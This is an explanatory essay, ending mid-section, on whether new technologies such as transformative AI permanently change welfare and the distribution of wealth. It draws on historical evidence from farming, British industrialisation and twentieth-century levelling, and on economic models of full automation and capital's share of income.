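# Irreversible Change in Welfare and Wealth from New Technology, and How to Govern Its Benefits

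## What would make a technological change irreversible?

A new technology can change how well people live and who owns what. Electric power lit homes and ran hospitals, and it made fortunes for the owners of electrical firms. Some such changes fade or give way to deliberate reform, while others last whether or not anyone still wants them. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay particular attention to lasting changes because AI may come to do much of the paid work that most households rely on for income.

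Suppose that a country adopts machines that triple its output within twenty years, and that a tenth of its people own all the machines. A generation later, most citizens want a different arrangement. By then the technology may have changed the level of welfare (how long and how well people live), the distribution of wealth (who owns the machines, land and company shares), and the citizens' ability to alter either of these, which depends on votes, courts, skills and bargaining power. One of these changes can last while another is reversed. The country could keep its high living standards permanently and still hand out shares in the machines by a law passed next year. Living standards could also collapse in a war while the same families went on owning whatever was left. The ability to alter things matters most for permanence, because a society that loses it can't correct a bad distribution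 of wealth or other mistakes, even when everyone can see them.

### Definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He chose those two because he believed both had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". Because the comparison leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or some AI-based technology, such as surveillance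 or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition. None of these requires a humanlike mind, but the bar is still high. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky wrote, later reported that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used a lower threshold, advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He meant effects of intermediate size, larger than the reorganisation of an industry and smaller than the industrial revolution. One of his reasons was that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. His examples include large gains in health and riches, wider inequality within and between countries, and new tools of state repression.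 Power, in his list, is close to the ability to change things later. But he did not specify how radical a change must be, or require that it last.

Economists tend to define transformative AI by growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the paper requires this growth to be at least three to five times its historical average. This threshold is easier to measure than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but it does not measure permanence, because productivity could grow quickly for ten years and then slow down again. Fast growth is also compatible with any division of the proceeds.

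In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) hold that every transformative technology has the potential to bring about "practically irreversible" change. They distinguish three levels, based on how broad and how extreme that change is.

- **Narrowly transformative** AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war between great powers while leaving most of economic life alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance or drone swarms might do this without any further technical advance.
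- **Transformative** AI would irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the whole economy would be one sign of it.
- **Radically transformative** AI would also shift the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, the sharp bend comes with the industrial revolution.

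They concede that the top level has no clean historical analogue, because the industrial revolution came from clusters of technologies and other changes in society rather than a single invention. For questions about wealth, the middle level is the most useful sense of "transformative AI" because it requires change that is both permanent and broad, but not on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some economic modellers have adopted it, including Maresca (2025) in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*.

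### The test of practical irreversibility

The idea of irreversibility behind these levels comes from environmental economics. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the way a system performs its function. He treated it as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything else can replace what has changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build on these variables to define a change as irreversible if its effects are long-lasting, if revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Nobody can be sure that a change could never be undone in theory, so they consider it irreversible in practice if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge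 and resources it has.

When a city tears up its tram tracks and runs buses instead, the effects may last for decades. The change meets the condition on duration but not the other two, because the city can afford to lay new track and the buses carry the passengers in the meantime. Electricity meets all three conditions. Its effects have lasted for more than a century. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that trying to eliminate it would cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting health care and international trade. No other source of energy could run a modern hospital or telephone network in its place.

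The words "any motivated group" make the test strict. A change is reversible by this standard if a national government could undo it in a year, even though a town may be powerless against it. The test also assumes that the group wants to act. If a majority could tax away a great fortune but prefers not to, the fortune is not practically irreversible, however long it lasts. It becomes practically irreversible when its owners can defeat every group that tries to take it away. Whether a distribution of wealth is permanent therefore depends heavily on how the distribution of power changes.

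Whether a change can be reversed also depends on the tools available at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for this by including the reversal of trends once thought practically irreversible among the marks of radically transformative AI. Anyone who predicts that AI will make some feature of society permanent has to consider whether later AI might let people undo it.

An irreversible change can be good. Electricity meets the test for irreversibility, and few people would want it gone. The industrial revolution started a self-sustaining growth in output that continues today, and quality of life has risen with it, whatever the effect on inequality. But irreversibility makes mistakes more harmful, because people who learn more later can no longer choose differently. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

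### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

A change can also persist because early choices have made it very costly to change course. This is called lock-in. It is the strong form of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts how QWERTY became the standard typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and then spent years rearranging the keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were introducing designs that avoided jamming altogether. One competing keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row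 of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and developed around Remington's layout. A typewriter is worth little to an office without a typist who knows its keys, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each new typist gave the next office a reason to buy one, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers, who could change a keyboard cheaply, adapted to them.

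*Path Dependence*, by Puffert, reproduces a numerical example of the general mechanism from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Two competing techniques each become more valuable as more people adopt them. After *n* people have adopted a technique, it is worth 10 + *n*/10 to the next adopter if it is technique A and 4 + 3*n*/10 if it is technique B. The first person chooses A, because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and everyone after that chooses A for the same reason. Once 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next adopter, while B, which nobody has tried, is still worth 4. If those 90 had chosen B, it would be worth 31. With equal numbers of adopters, B catches up with A at 30, but no one gains by being among B's first 30 adopters.

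The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the theory and the example. They argued that people look ahead, so the owner of technique B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. If nobody finds such a remedy worthwhile, they reasoned, the cost of switching must exceed the benefit, and staying with the existing technique is efficient. Puffert, who defends the concept of path dependence, replies that people usually lack such foresight when a technology is new and unproven, so lock-in can occur before anyone knows the payoffs.

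The critics seriously weakened David's claims about the keyboard itself. He had cited wartime US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, which found that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such large gains was dubious. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, and the experiments they trusted suggested that retraining would never be profitable. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their critique for Reason magazine, they granted that the past influences the future but objected to the "juicy version" of the theory, in which people stay trapped in choices that no longer suit them and markets cannot be trusted.

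They had much less to say about how QWERTY became the standard. According to Puffert, they never answered David's point about typing schools and gave no evidence that the makers of rival machines had trained typists themselves. So David's claim that the industry standardised on "the wrong system" looks weak, but his account of how it standardised remains plausible.

QWERTY has lasted, whether or not it is a good layout, but it would not count as practically irreversible. Dvorak does the same job, David mentions a 1980s Apple computer with a built-in switch between the two layouts, and a determined government could teach Dvorak to a single generation of schoolchildren. Lock-in is a weaker condition than irreversibility because people can still switch, though hardly anyone thinks it worth the trouble.

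Railways show that lock-in can outlive its causes. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson was used to it from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. None of that early equipment is still in use, but railways replaced track and wheels at different times, and each replacement had to fit what remained. Puffert adds that path dependence can decide who profits even when every possible outcome is equally efficient, because the returns go to the firm whose product becomes the standard.

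### Income, wealth and how to measure their distribution

Income is what a person receives over a period, and wealth is what a person owns at a given moment. A nurse with no savings who earns $40,000 a year has the same income as an investor whose $1 million of assets yields 4 percent a year. If a machine takes over the nurse's job, her income falls to zero, while the investor still receives $40,000 a year and can leave the $1 million to his children.

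The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, towards 1, where one person has everything. For *n* people with an average income of *m*, it is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, counting each pair once, divided by *n*²*m*. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, list all three measures among the indicators to track as AI advances.

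Suppose five people do equal work and together produce 100 units a year. The capital share is 36 percent, the value in Maresca's model, and one of the five owns all the capital. Each person earns 12.8 units from work, and the owner receives another 36 from capital. The owner therefore has 36 units more than each of the other four, whose incomes are equal. These gaps add up to 288 when each pair is counted twice, and dividing by 2 × 25 × 20 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.29. Now suppose a new technology triples output and cuts the labour share to 20 percent.

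| | Before | After, one owner | After, five equal owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour share | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| Income of each of the four workers | 12.8 | 12 | 60 |
| Income of the fifth person | 48.8 | 252 | 60 |
| Gini coefficient of income | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

With one owner, the workers end up slightly poorer in an economy three times as rich. A falling labour share does not always make workers poorer. If it had fallen only to 30 percent, each worker would have earned 18 units, well above the old wage. How far the share falls depends on how readily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The distribution of wealth does not change, and its Gini coefficient stays at 0.80, the highest value possible among five people. Income inequality more than doubles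 because the technology makes this existing pattern of ownership matter more for people's incomes.

The Gini coefficient cannot show whether such a pattern is permanent. If the owner and one of the workers traded places every year, it would still be 0.80. New entries in a register of shareholders would be enough to go from one owner to five, provided that somebody has the power to order them. Maresca's model assigns control of AI labour to households once, on the date of the invention, according to the wealth each holds then, with no later correction.

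## Did earlier technological revolutions change the distribution of wealth for good?

Earlier technologies changed the distribution of wealth much more slowly than Maresca's model assumes for AI, and people often had time to change it again. Farming took millennia to produce lasting inequality, and British factories took decades to raise most workers' wages. Industrialisation also opened a gap between countries, but in the twentieth century the industrial countries became far more equal internally without giving up the technology.

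### Farming and the size of houses

Archaeologists use the floor area of houses to estimate wealth in prehistoric societies, because they cannot list what each household owned. For a 2017 paper in Nature, Timothy Kohler and his colleagues measured houses at 63 sites or groups of sites and calculated a Gini coefficient of house size for each. Washington State University's summary, *The roots of inequality* (2017), gives medians of 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale growers and 0.35 for larger farming societies. Inequality kept rising in the Old World but levelled off in the New World, which had no draft animals. Kohler's team thinks that oxen let richer farmers work more land, which eventually created a class of landless peasants.

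In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) revised the timing using a much larger dataset of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. They dated each site by how long farming had been common in its area.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Mean Gini of house sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
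| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality barely rose in the first 1,500 years of farming, so planting crops cannot have been enough to cause it. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2,000 years before and after crops, herding and animal traction each became common, and found no robust change in inequality after any of them. Farming made a surplus possible, but people could share it, or produce no more than before and work less.

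Land scarcity seems to have mattered more. An extra field is worth more than an extra worker when land is scarce, and less when it is plentiful. This matters for inequality because parents can leave land to their children, but not the labour of free workers. In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) sorted sites by whether labour or land limited production. The mean Gini was 0.239 for labour-limited sites and 0.394 for land-limited sites, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

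Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, trace the shift in western Eurasia to the ox-drawn plough, which made land and animals scarce relative to people. They explain why inequality then lasted with a simple model of inheritance. Let *w* be the logarithm of a person's wealth, *w*′ that of the parents, *m* the average and *e* a random shock such as a good harvest or a dead ox:

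*w* = *βw*′ + (1 − *β*)*m* + *e*

The number *β* measures how much of a family's advantage or disadvantage passes to its children. Over many generations, inequality (the variance of *w*) settles at the variance of *e* divided by 1 − *β*². Among small-scale farming societies that anthropologists have studied, *β* for material wealth averages 0.476, so inheritance multiplies the effect of luck by about 1.3. If property became easier to pass on and *β* rose to 0.8, the multiplier would be about 2.8. The gap between rich and poor would persist even as individual families rose and fell.

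Bowles and Fochesato date the start of enduring inequality in the region to at least four millennia after the first farmers. They argue that it also needed early states, which helped elites keep what they had, and later slavery, which turned labour into heritable property. They describe many of these inferences as plausible conjectures. The plough's role is open to doubt, since Kerig and colleagues expected inequality to jump when ploughing arrived but found no clear jump. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean house Gini of about 0.21 in that part of central Europe, with no significant rise between early and late prehistory. People there buried valuable goods with the dead, and they could leave a settlement whose leaders grew too powerful.

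Iron smelting, by contrast, was associated with lower inequality in the global data. Kohler and colleagues suggest that iron raised the output of poorer people more than it enriched elites. Cheap iron weapons may also have let rulers raise much larger armies, which would have given ordinary people some bargaining power.

House size is a rough measure of wealth inequality. Great Zimbabwe, the Iron Age capital in southern Africa, has a house-size Gini of only 0.256, yet *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence of differences in wealth there. Graves in the Carpathian Basin give Ginis above 0.7, more than three times the figure for houses. *But some were more equal than others*, which compares households at Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Turkey, leaves out building size. The homes of enslaved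 people are also hard to find. The highest ancient Gini in the 2017 study, 0.59, is based on house size, while the 0.80 it cites for the United States in 2000 covers household wealth of all kinds, so the two are not comparable. The evidence that inequality rose, and that it rose late, is better than the evidence on how high it went.

### British industrialisation and Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, considers this a fair description of the preceding decades. By his figures, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. The profit rate rose from near 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about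 60 percent to around half.

From 1840 to 1900, by contrast, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent, and by 1900 labour's share of income was back where it had started. In Allen's model, new techniques raised the demand for capital and therefore its return. Property owners did the saving, so higher profits paid for more factories and machines. Around mid-century the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to grow with productivity. On this account, investment ended the pause in wage growth without any need for redistribution. Other historians attribute more of the pause to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

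Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that workers' share of income did not fall in the nineteenth century. His argument depends on which prices are used to adjust wages for inflation. Workers' living standards depend on how much bread and rent a wage will buy, but labour's share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the economy produces, which included cotton cloth, whose price was dropping fast. By 1840, output per worker was 44 percent above its 1770 level, while wages had risen by 27 percent measured against the cost of living and 40 percent measured against the price of output. Living standards therefore lagged behind output per worker, while workers' share of income held roughly steady, at 61 percent in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 percent of income, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell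 from 22 to 8.5 percent.

Crafts makes this case with Allen's own wage data, and other series are more favourable to workers. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real earnings rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) puts the rise at 35 percent, using payments to workers hired by the year because day wages do not show how many days people worked. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative to Allen's. The claim that capitalists took most of the gains from industrialisation therefore looks doubtful, but workers' purchasing power more likely than not lagged behind output for some decades.

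If Crafts is right, the episode is also a poor precedent for a sudden leap in productivity. Output per worker grew by just under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770, and steam power contributed almost nothing to that growth.

Some workers never recovered, regardless of how the average worker fared. The number of hand-loom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 because mechanical spinning had made yarn cheap and weaving profitable. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. By 1830 the power loom had pushed it back down to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained.

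### The gap between industrial and other countries

Industrialisation also opened a wealth gap between regions of the world, though historians disagree about when. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was about as well off as England until the late eighteenth century. He compared life expectancy, consumption of goods such as cloth and sugar, and how well markets worked. In his view, Britain pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and because the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have required scarce land at home.

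Critics date the split earlier. Allen's work on wages shows that eighteenth-century workers in Britain and the Low Countries earned more than workers anywhere else in Eurasia. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated national income instead and concluded that China had fallen behind before the industrial revolution. If so, steam and factories greatly widened an existing gap.

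According to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, the average Briton had about 2.8 times the income of the average Chinese person in 1820, 15 times in 1950 and 3.5 times in 2008. China closed most of the gap in the three decades after its market reforms of 1978, but the ratio was still higher in 2008 than in 1820.

Many other countries have gained much less. *Can nighttime lights serve as a proxy for economic inequality*, a study of Spain, cites global figures in which the ratio of income between the richest tenth of countries and the poorest half fell from about 50 to just under 40.

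To industrialize, a poor country needed capital, skills and a government free to act. Japan was building modern industry before 1900, so the machines themselves did not keep poor countries poor. But for several generations, the people who most wanted to catch up with rich countries often lacked the power to try. Nineteenth-century India, for example, was under British rule and could not set its own tariffs to protect its textile makers.

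### The fall in wealth inequality after 1914

Rising wages in Victorian Britain did little to spread ownership. In *Top Wealth Shares in the UK over More than a Century*, Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018) use records of the estates people left at death to estimate that the richest 1 percent owned roughly 70 percent of personal wealth just before the First World War and around a fifth by about 1980. The top share fell similarly in other rich countries, though it generally started lower in the United States.

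Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) attributes the fall first to the shocks of 1914 to 1945. War destroyed buildings and factories, inflation wiped out the value of government bonds, and investors lost their foreign assets. Steeply progressive taxes then kept the old fortunes from growing back; the top income tax rate in the United States stayed above 90 percent through most of the 1950s. In Bowles and Fochesato's model, the wars were a large shock and inheritance taxes lowered *β*.

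The historian Walter Scheidel gives violence an even larger role, arguing in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only plague, revolution, mass warfare and state collapse have ever reduced inequality substantially. He regards high taxes and strong unions as largely products of the world wars, because governments that conscript millions have to offer them something in return. Kohler found a similar pattern among the ancient Pueblo people of the American Southwest, where four periods of rising inequality each ended in violence and greater equality.

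The wider archaeological record is more mixed. McCoy and colleagues found that fortified settlements in Southwest Asia were no more unequal than unfortified ones for about 4,000 years after farming began, but then became markedly more so. Fortified settlements with internal walls were the most unequal, with Ginis above 0.55, and the walls probably protected the rich from their neighbours as well as from invaders. Collapse did not reliably reduce inequality. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, found that inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended but rose in central Mexico after the city of Teotihuacan declined.

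The main challenge to Scheidel's account of the twentieth century comes from the economist Daniel Waldenström, who argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that the share of wealth held by the rich fell mainly because everyone else acquired homes and pensions. Of his cases, Sweden is the hardest for Scheidel to explain, because wealth became much more equal there too, although the country was neutral in both world wars. Scheidel answers that Sweden also armed, mobilised and raised taxes in response to the wars around it.

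Unions and schools help explain how ordinary households came to have money to save. Using American opinion polls since 1936, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) found in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* that union households earned about 10 to 20 percent more than similar households, and that unions account for a significant part of the fall in income inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Goldin and Katz (2008) showed in *The Race between Education and Technology* that American schools increased the supply of educated workers faster than employers' demand for them grew, which narrowed pay gaps for much of the century. Both studies concern income rather than wealth, so they support Waldenström's account only indirectly. Wages, schooling and home ownership probably explain more of the gains among ordinary households, while war and taxation probably explain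 more of the losses at the top.

The fall in wealth inequality did not last everywhere. In Britain it stopped around 1980. *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2016) estimates that the richest 0.1 percent of Americans increased their share of the country's wealth from 7 percent in 1978 to 22 percent in 2012. Other economists, using different assumptions about investment returns, find a smaller rise.

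### What lasted, and what depended on labour

The technologies come closest to meeting the test of practical irreversibility. No group could return the world's population to foraging without mass starvation, and the higher living standards that came with industry have mostly survived wars and depressions. Inequality within countries does not meet the test, because it both rose and fell under much the same technology. Gaps between countries don't meet it either, since China closed most of its gap with richer countries, but they lasted through the lifetimes of several generations of the people they harmed.

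These precedents are a weaker guide to a technology that replaces labour, because owners in all four episodes still needed other people's work. Allen's pause ended when additional capital raised the demand for workers. Unions could stop production by striking, and governments at war needed millions of soldiers and factory hands. If machines could do all of this work, the forces that reversed earlier inequality might be missing. We cannot tell from history whether other forces, such as voting, would be enough alone.

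The plough is the nearest parallel to AI, since it made property more valuable relative to labour, though it still needed a person to operate it. Inequality was higher where land was the scarce factor, but it also varied with politics. Bogaard and colleagues found that in western Asia, Europe and South America, land-limited societies with more collective government had lower Gini coefficients than those with less. In a Santa Fe Institute article on his research, Bowles similarly expects AI's effect on inequality to depend on whether economic elites can further concentrate both their political power and their ownership of the new machines.

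## Could full automation fix the distribution of wealth permanently?

In every earlier technological revolution, owners needed workers, which limited how far profits could pull away from wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argue that full automation would remove this limit. Piketty claimed that large fortunes tend to grow faster than everyone else's wealth, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They expect almost everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

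Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still have jobs, and might even earn high wages, but production would not depend on their work. Trammell and Patel do not predict when this will happen.

### Complements and substitutes

As long as machines need people to run them, each extra machine earns less than the last, just as a carpenter who owns two hammers gains little from a third. Workers also become scarcer relative to machines and can charge more. Rich people who save a lot therefore lower the return on capital and raise wages. Inequality could still grow for other reasons, but Trammell and Patel think that the inequality due to capital accumulation has historically corrected itself.

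The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, *s* is 2. When *s* is constant, and capital and labour each earn what they add to output at the margin, their incomes follow this rule:

capital income / labour income = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*)

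*K*/*L* is the amount of capital per worker, set to 1 at the start, and *a* is the initial capital share. Suppose *a* is one third, so capital earns half as much as labour, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which leaves capital with about 5 percent of income. If *s* is 1, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at 0.5. If *s* is 2, the exponent is one half, the ratio rises to 1.58, and capital gets 61 percent. The same assumptions give output, wages and returns, shown here as multiples of their starting values.

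| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Wages rise in all three cases because workers have more equipment to use. But with an elasticity of 2, wages rise much less than output, while the total income of capital owners grows more than fivefold. At that elasticity, a thousandfold increase in capital per worker would raise capital's share of income to 94 percent. The calculation holds technology fixed. A machine that takes over workers' tasks directly can also cut their pay.

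Most evidence puts the historical elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. Piketty points to contrary evidence from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Capital fell relative to output, which should have raised capital's share of income if the elasticity were below one, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations, including the unusually heavy regulation of capital in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argues that the anomaly disappears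 after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

Robots that could do any human job would raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, because extra machines would no longer need people to operate, repair and build them. Accumulating capital would then raise capital's share of income instead of lowering it. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) also found that, under some conditions, accumulation alone can cause a sustained fall in labour's share.

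### Who would own the machines

As capital's share of income rises, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that is now offline.) About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income went to capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75.

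Poorer people, however, tend to own the wrong assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and it sits on little valuable land. The median US house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are a better claim on automated production, but in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of the publicly traded shares owned by households, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if each group divided its shares equally among its members, so the true figure is probably higher.

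Small savers find it even harder to invest in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. These companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, which Trammell and Patel attribute to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders struggle to value a secret technology, so small investors offer less for it than large ones who can investigate. Trammell and Patel expect the share to keep rising, though they say AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value.

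Trammell sounded less worried in June 2026, when Patel interviewed him and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell guessed that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole market, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon. Anthropic has since filed to do so.

Patel pointed out that index funds, which hold shares in a broad range of companies, did not exist when the Rockefellers made their money. A few companies account for most of the growth since then, and an heir who missed them fell behind. He suggested that the family's members might be trillionaires today if they could have bought an index fund. Cheap index funds let a nurse's savings keep up with the economy, but they also protect old fortunes from bad investments, so they could make an unequal distribution last longer.

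### High inequality and growing inequality

If, after full automation, everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, every family's wealth would grow at the same rate and its share of the total would never change. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 in this case. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

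The wealth gap keeps growing if some people persistently save more or earn higher returns. When nobody has a wage, a family's wealth grows at its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of its income that it saves. If two families both earn 8 percent a year, and one saves three quarters of its income while the other saves half, their fortunes grow at 6 and 4 percent. Two equal fortunes would differ by a factor of about 6.7 after a century (1.06¹⁰⁰/1.04¹⁰⁰) and 45 after two centuries. The family that saves less would still become much richer, with its fortune multiplying about fiftyfold in a century.

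Differences in saving can also change who is richest. At these rates, a family that saves more but starts with a tenth of its neighbour's wealth would overtake the neighbour in about 120 years. Trammell and Patel therefore limit their prediction to the initially rich who save the most and invest for the long run. But a family that starts with no wealth and has no wages to save cannot catch up at any rate of return.

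Investing for the long run also means taking the right amount of risk. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50 percent or lose 40 percent each year. Its average return is 5 percent, yet an investor who puts all her money into it loses a tenth over one good year and one bad one, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. If she keeps a quarter of her money in the investment and the rest in cash, she gains just over 1 percent over the same two years, because 1.125 × 0.9 is 1.0125. The Kelly rule is a formula for the share to invest so that wealth grows fastest in the long run, which here is one quarter. Trammell and Patel note that when people have equal saving rates and opportunities, those who follow something close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

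The gap in returns also exists because large funds can hire better managers and spread the fixed costs of finding good investments over more money. Piketty documents that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. AI could narrow this advantage by giving everyone good advice cheaply. Trammell and Patel doubt that the advantage would vanish, and think it very unlikely that the poor would ever earn higher returns than the rich.

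At present, new businesses help keep wealth from concentrating in the largest old fortunes. Small firms that grow very fast, often by taking customers from established ones, account for a significant part of each year's growth. Their founders and early employees own much of the stock, so the largest existing investors don't get all of the biggest new fortunes. If AI systems founded and ran these firms, whoever owned the AI would collect the founders' share too.

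Heirs who squander their inheritance would still break up fortunes. But in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working, so parents would have a strong reason to limit what their children can spend. Trammell and Patel expect more people to use trusts that pass wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and think it may be easier to commit AI agents than humans to such a policy. Charitable foundations could grow as well. American law generally makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

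### Would capital's share reach 100 percent?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that easier substitution of capital for labour would raise capital's share of income, but he disputes that the share would therefore reach 100 percent. He argues that labour's share would disappear only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital kept growing relative to labour forever.

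Perfect substitution alone does not reduce workers' share of income to zero, at least under the formula above. With an infinite elasticity, a tenfold rise in capital per worker gives capital 83 percent of income and workers 17 percent. Workers' share approaches zero only if capital keeps accumulating or if people become useless at every task. The case for a vanishing labour share therefore depends mainly on whether capital would ever stop accumulating.

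Albrecht answers this with supply and demand. Firms pay less for capital as it becomes more abundant. Savers provide it only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting, and he suggests 3 to 5 percent a year for the waiting. If the return falls to this minimum, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share of income.

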